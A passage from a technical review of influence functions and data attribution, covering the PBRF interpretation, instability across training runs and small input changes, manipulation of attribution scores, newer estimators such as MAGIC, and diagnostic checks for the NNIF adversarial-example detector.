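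The first term is the average of the Bregman divergence *D*ᵢ over the training examples. The divergence grows as the model's outputs move away from its current ones. When the loss is half the squared error, *D*ᵢ is half the squared difference between the new and current outputs. If the model currently outputs 3 for an example labelled 5, ordinary training pulls the output towards 5, but this term holds it at 3. The trained parameters are therefore the best solution when *ε* is 0, even if training stopped early. The last term is the damping penalty. Bae and colleagues call the solution, as a function of *ε*, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

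They deleted 20 random training examples from MNIST, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with all three possible answers. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
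| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, none of the correlations with retraining from scratch can be distinguished from zero. Those with the PBRF are clearly higher.

Later work has largely accepted this interpretation. Grosse and colleagues evaluated EK-FAC against the PBRF. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact influence for the PBRF, rather than just a rough version of the classical influence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

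How much the distinction matters depends on the task. A detector such as NNIF identifies the training examples that support the current model's prediction, without retraining, so the PBRF may be close to the right quantity to estimate. But a defender who deletes suspected poisons and retrains needs to know the effect of retraining.

### Training the same model twice

The true effect of an example can also differ between training runs. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using the same 1,000 images but different random starting parameters. They compared the influence scores from each pair of runs. For influence functions, they used the exact inverse Hessian with damping.

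| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Overlap in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting each example and retraining | 0.04 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 56% |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.66 | 59% |
| Expected by chance | 0 | 10% |

Even the retraining results from one run are almost useless for predicting those from another. This task may exaggerate the problem, because 0s and 1s are so easy to tell apart that deleting one image changes very little, and the measured change is mostly noise. But the result shows why a good estimate for one model may not apply to another.

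Averaging the scores over 20 models made TracIn more consistent, raising its correlation from 0.75 to 0.94. Influence functions stayed near zero.

Influence scores can be consistent between runs without being useful. On a second dataset, of handwritten As and Bs, the dot product of gradients had a correlation of 0.91 between runs. But when K and Søgaard added a backdoor, the averaged dot-product scores did not identify the poisoned examples, whereas TracIn's did.

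The order of the training data can have a similar effect. Panda and colleagues swapped the first two examples of one class in a subset of MNIST. One of them had high influence when it came early and much lower influence when it came later.

They also point out that randomness in training makes "most influential" ambiguous. Suppose that deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. The first example should matter more to someone who trains once, and the second to someone who trains many times and keeps the best model.

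### Small changes to the input

The most worrying instability for a detector is caused by changes to the input, because an attacker controls it. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to an image that would alter its most influential training examples but not its predicted class. They used Inception and retrained only the last layer on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers.

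This attack is simple because, for a given training example, the term *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) in the influence formula does not depend on the test image. The attacker only has to work out how each pixel affects the test gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues shifted each pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction reduced the influence of the three most influential training images.

When an attack shifted pixel values by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, only two of the five most influential images remained in the top five on average, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, a sunflower's most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network had become more confident that it was a sunflower. Random shifts of about 10 lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

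Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the formula may be working correctly in both cases. The network itself responds differently to two images that look the same, and the influences reflect that difference.

They also found that the pixel changes with the most effect on influence were roughly at right angles to those with the most effect on the prediction. An attacker might therefore be able to change the prediction and still have some freedom to choose which training examples appear helpful. The attacker could also use this freedom to make normal images set off false alarms.

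It is less clear whether this would defeat NNIF, which compares influence with distance. In a two-class model that uses only its last layer, the prediction error multiplies every influence by the same amount, so the ranking depends only on the embedding. The attack must therefore have moved the embedding, which may also have changed the nearest neighbours, but Ghorbani and colleagues did not measure the distances. If influence and distance changed together, NNIF would detect nothing unusual.

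### Deliberate manipulation of attributions

An attacker who can alter the training process or data has more ways to distort influence estimates. Much of the research on these attacks concerns payment, since a company might use influence scores to decide how much to pay each data provider.

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) showed in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that an adversary can systematically tamper with influence scores for logistic regression models trained on image embeddings. Influence estimates usually match the results of retraining well for such models, so an estimator can be accurate and still be vulnerable to manipulation.

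*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) describes two attacks a data provider could use to inflate its payment. The first requires some knowledge of the data distribution and raised payments by at least 200%. The second requires only the ability to query the model. Many attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high influence, so this attack uses adversarial examples to create unusual ones. It raised payments by 185% to 643%.

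A method similar to these attacks might work against a detector, although the attacks were not aimed at one. If an attacker can make chosen examples look influential, a defender who uses FIT might waste time on decoys. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers rarely consider participants who manipulate scores while keeping the model useful.

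### What do newer estimators improve?

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the assumption that training has reached a minimum. Their method calculates exactly how the final test loss would respond to a slight change in each training example's weight, by working backwards through the whole training run:

1. Start with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters.
2. Go back one training step and calculate how each example used in that step affected the final loss.
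3. Work out how the final loss depends on the parameters before that step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

With plain gradient descent, an example's contribution at one step is −*η* times the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the final loss. TracIn uses a similar product, but with the gradient of the test loss at that step, so it does not account for how later training might strengthen or undo the effect.

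When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained a small ResNet, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses. The best existing methods they tested reached about 0.25. For a two-billion-parameter language model, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods roughly zero.

MAGIC extrapolates along a straight line, as ordinary influence functions do. Its accuracy therefore suggests that the older methods fail mainly because they calculate the wrong slope, and less because a straight line is a poor approximation. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line error was small. The approximation does get worse as more data is removed, and MAGIC's correlation was lower when 20% was missing.

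The method fixes all the randomness in training, so its predictions apply to only one run. It also requires a training process in which small changes in weight have smooth effects, and many standard processes have to be adjusted first.

For each test input, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. By the earlier estimate, NNIF can score about 100 images with the computation of one training run, so one MAGIC query would take as long as several hundred NNIF queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many test inputs by compressing the calculation.

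Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, remove the inverse Hessian instead. They sample many slightly different versions of the trained parameters, favouring those with a low training loss, and record the loss of each version on every training and test example. The influence is then

influence = −covariance(training loss, test loss)

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the covariance is positive and the training example is helpful. With one parameter of curvature *h*, the samples have a variance of 1/*h*, and two losses with slopes *a* and *b* have a covariance of *ab*/*h*. The negative of this covariance, −*ab*/*h*, is the ordinary influence. With many parameters and a more complicated loss, the covariance also includes effects that the ordinary formula leaves out.

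The method works on any type of layer, whereas EK-FAC handles only some, and it predicted retraining results at least as well. Its weak point is the sampling, which is difficult for neural networks and may be biased. The user also has to choose how far the samples may stray from the trained parameters, with no established rule for doing so.

The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, described earlier, already uses this principle. Panda and colleagues have tried their estimator, f-INE, on poisoned text. Ilyas and Engstrom evaluated MAGIC on random deletions, so their results don't show how well it would find an attack.

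### Why did NNIF work anyway?

On CIFAR-100, NNIF detected PGD attacks on a 34-layer ResNet with an AUC of 96.60%. Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates for an 18-layer ResNet on the same dataset had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the results of retraining. How could a detector succeed with such poor estimates?

Cohen and colleagues' choice of test images makes this more puzzling. They kept only normal images that the network classified correctly, and these tend to have a low loss. On CIFAR-10, the influence estimates were generally worse for images with a median loss than for those with the highest loss.

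A plausible but untested explanation is that NNIF needs only a rough group of helpful examples. Mixing up the 10th and 40th most helpful examples would hardly matter if both were in the right part of the embedding space.

Basu and colleagues mostly measured how well the estimates ranked the 40 most influential examples, which is a much harder test. If estimated and true influence both followed bell curves over 50,000 training images, with a correlation of 0.4, the correlation among the 40 images with the highest estimates would be only about 0.11, because their estimates are so similar. Yet the average true influence of those 40 would be 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about nine in ten training images. Real influence scores don't follow a bell curve, so this example shows only that the top 40 can be useful as a group even if they are poorly ranked.

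K and Søgaard's results support the same conclusion. Rankings of influence scores from different training runs were almost unrelated. The top tenths overlapped by 26%, well above the 10% expected by chance, but about three quarters of the examples in them still changed between runs.

Other evidence fits less well. Basu and colleagues also estimated the combined influence of groups of training examples. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, their estimates had correlations of 0.01 to 0.18 with the results of retraining, depending on group size. They describe these results as preliminary. The test measured how well the estimates predict which groups matter more than others, not whether the top group matters more than a random one.

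NNIF may not need true influence. Its public code stops LiSSA so early that the scores are close to plain dot products of gradients. In the experiment with 0s and 1s, such dot products were far more consistent between training runs than exact influence functions. Stopping early may therefore have helped the detector by giving it a more consistent measure of similarity, even though it estimates the effect of retraining less accurately.

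Three changes to NNIF would help separate these explanations:

- Shuffle the order of the helpful examples before fitting the logistic regression. If the AUC stays the same, the ranking within the group is unimportant.
- Replace a growing share of the group with random training images of the predicted class, the comparison missing from the original tests. A steep fall in the AUC would mean that influence adds something.
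- Compute the scores with plain dot products, EK-FAC and MAGIC on the same network, and measure how well each one predicts retraining. If the AUC does not rise with accuracy, the detector doesn't depend on accurate influence.

The third test is practical for a small network. MAGIC took about 15 minutes per CIFAR-10 test image on one GPU, so 500 images would take around five days.

NNIF also did much worse on CIFAR-100 against DeepFool and EAD than against PGD. Poor influence estimates might be one reason, but the detectors that don't use influence also did poorly against those attacks.

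### Warning signs

A user can look for most of these problems with a few extra calculations or training runs.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Change the damping by a factor of ten | The most influential examples change | The ranking depends on nearly flat directions |
| Double the number of LiSSA steps | The scores keep changing | The inverse-Hessian calculation has not converged |
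| Train a little longer on the same data | The test loss changes by more than the predicted influence | Training had not reached a minimum |
| Retrain with a different random seed | The top tenths overlap by little more than 10% | The scores describe one training run, not the data in general |
| Add faint random noise to the input | The most influential examples change but the prediction doesn't | An attacker could probably manipulate the scores |
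| Remove the top group and retrain, then do the same with a random group | The two removals have similar effects | The estimates do not identify influential data |
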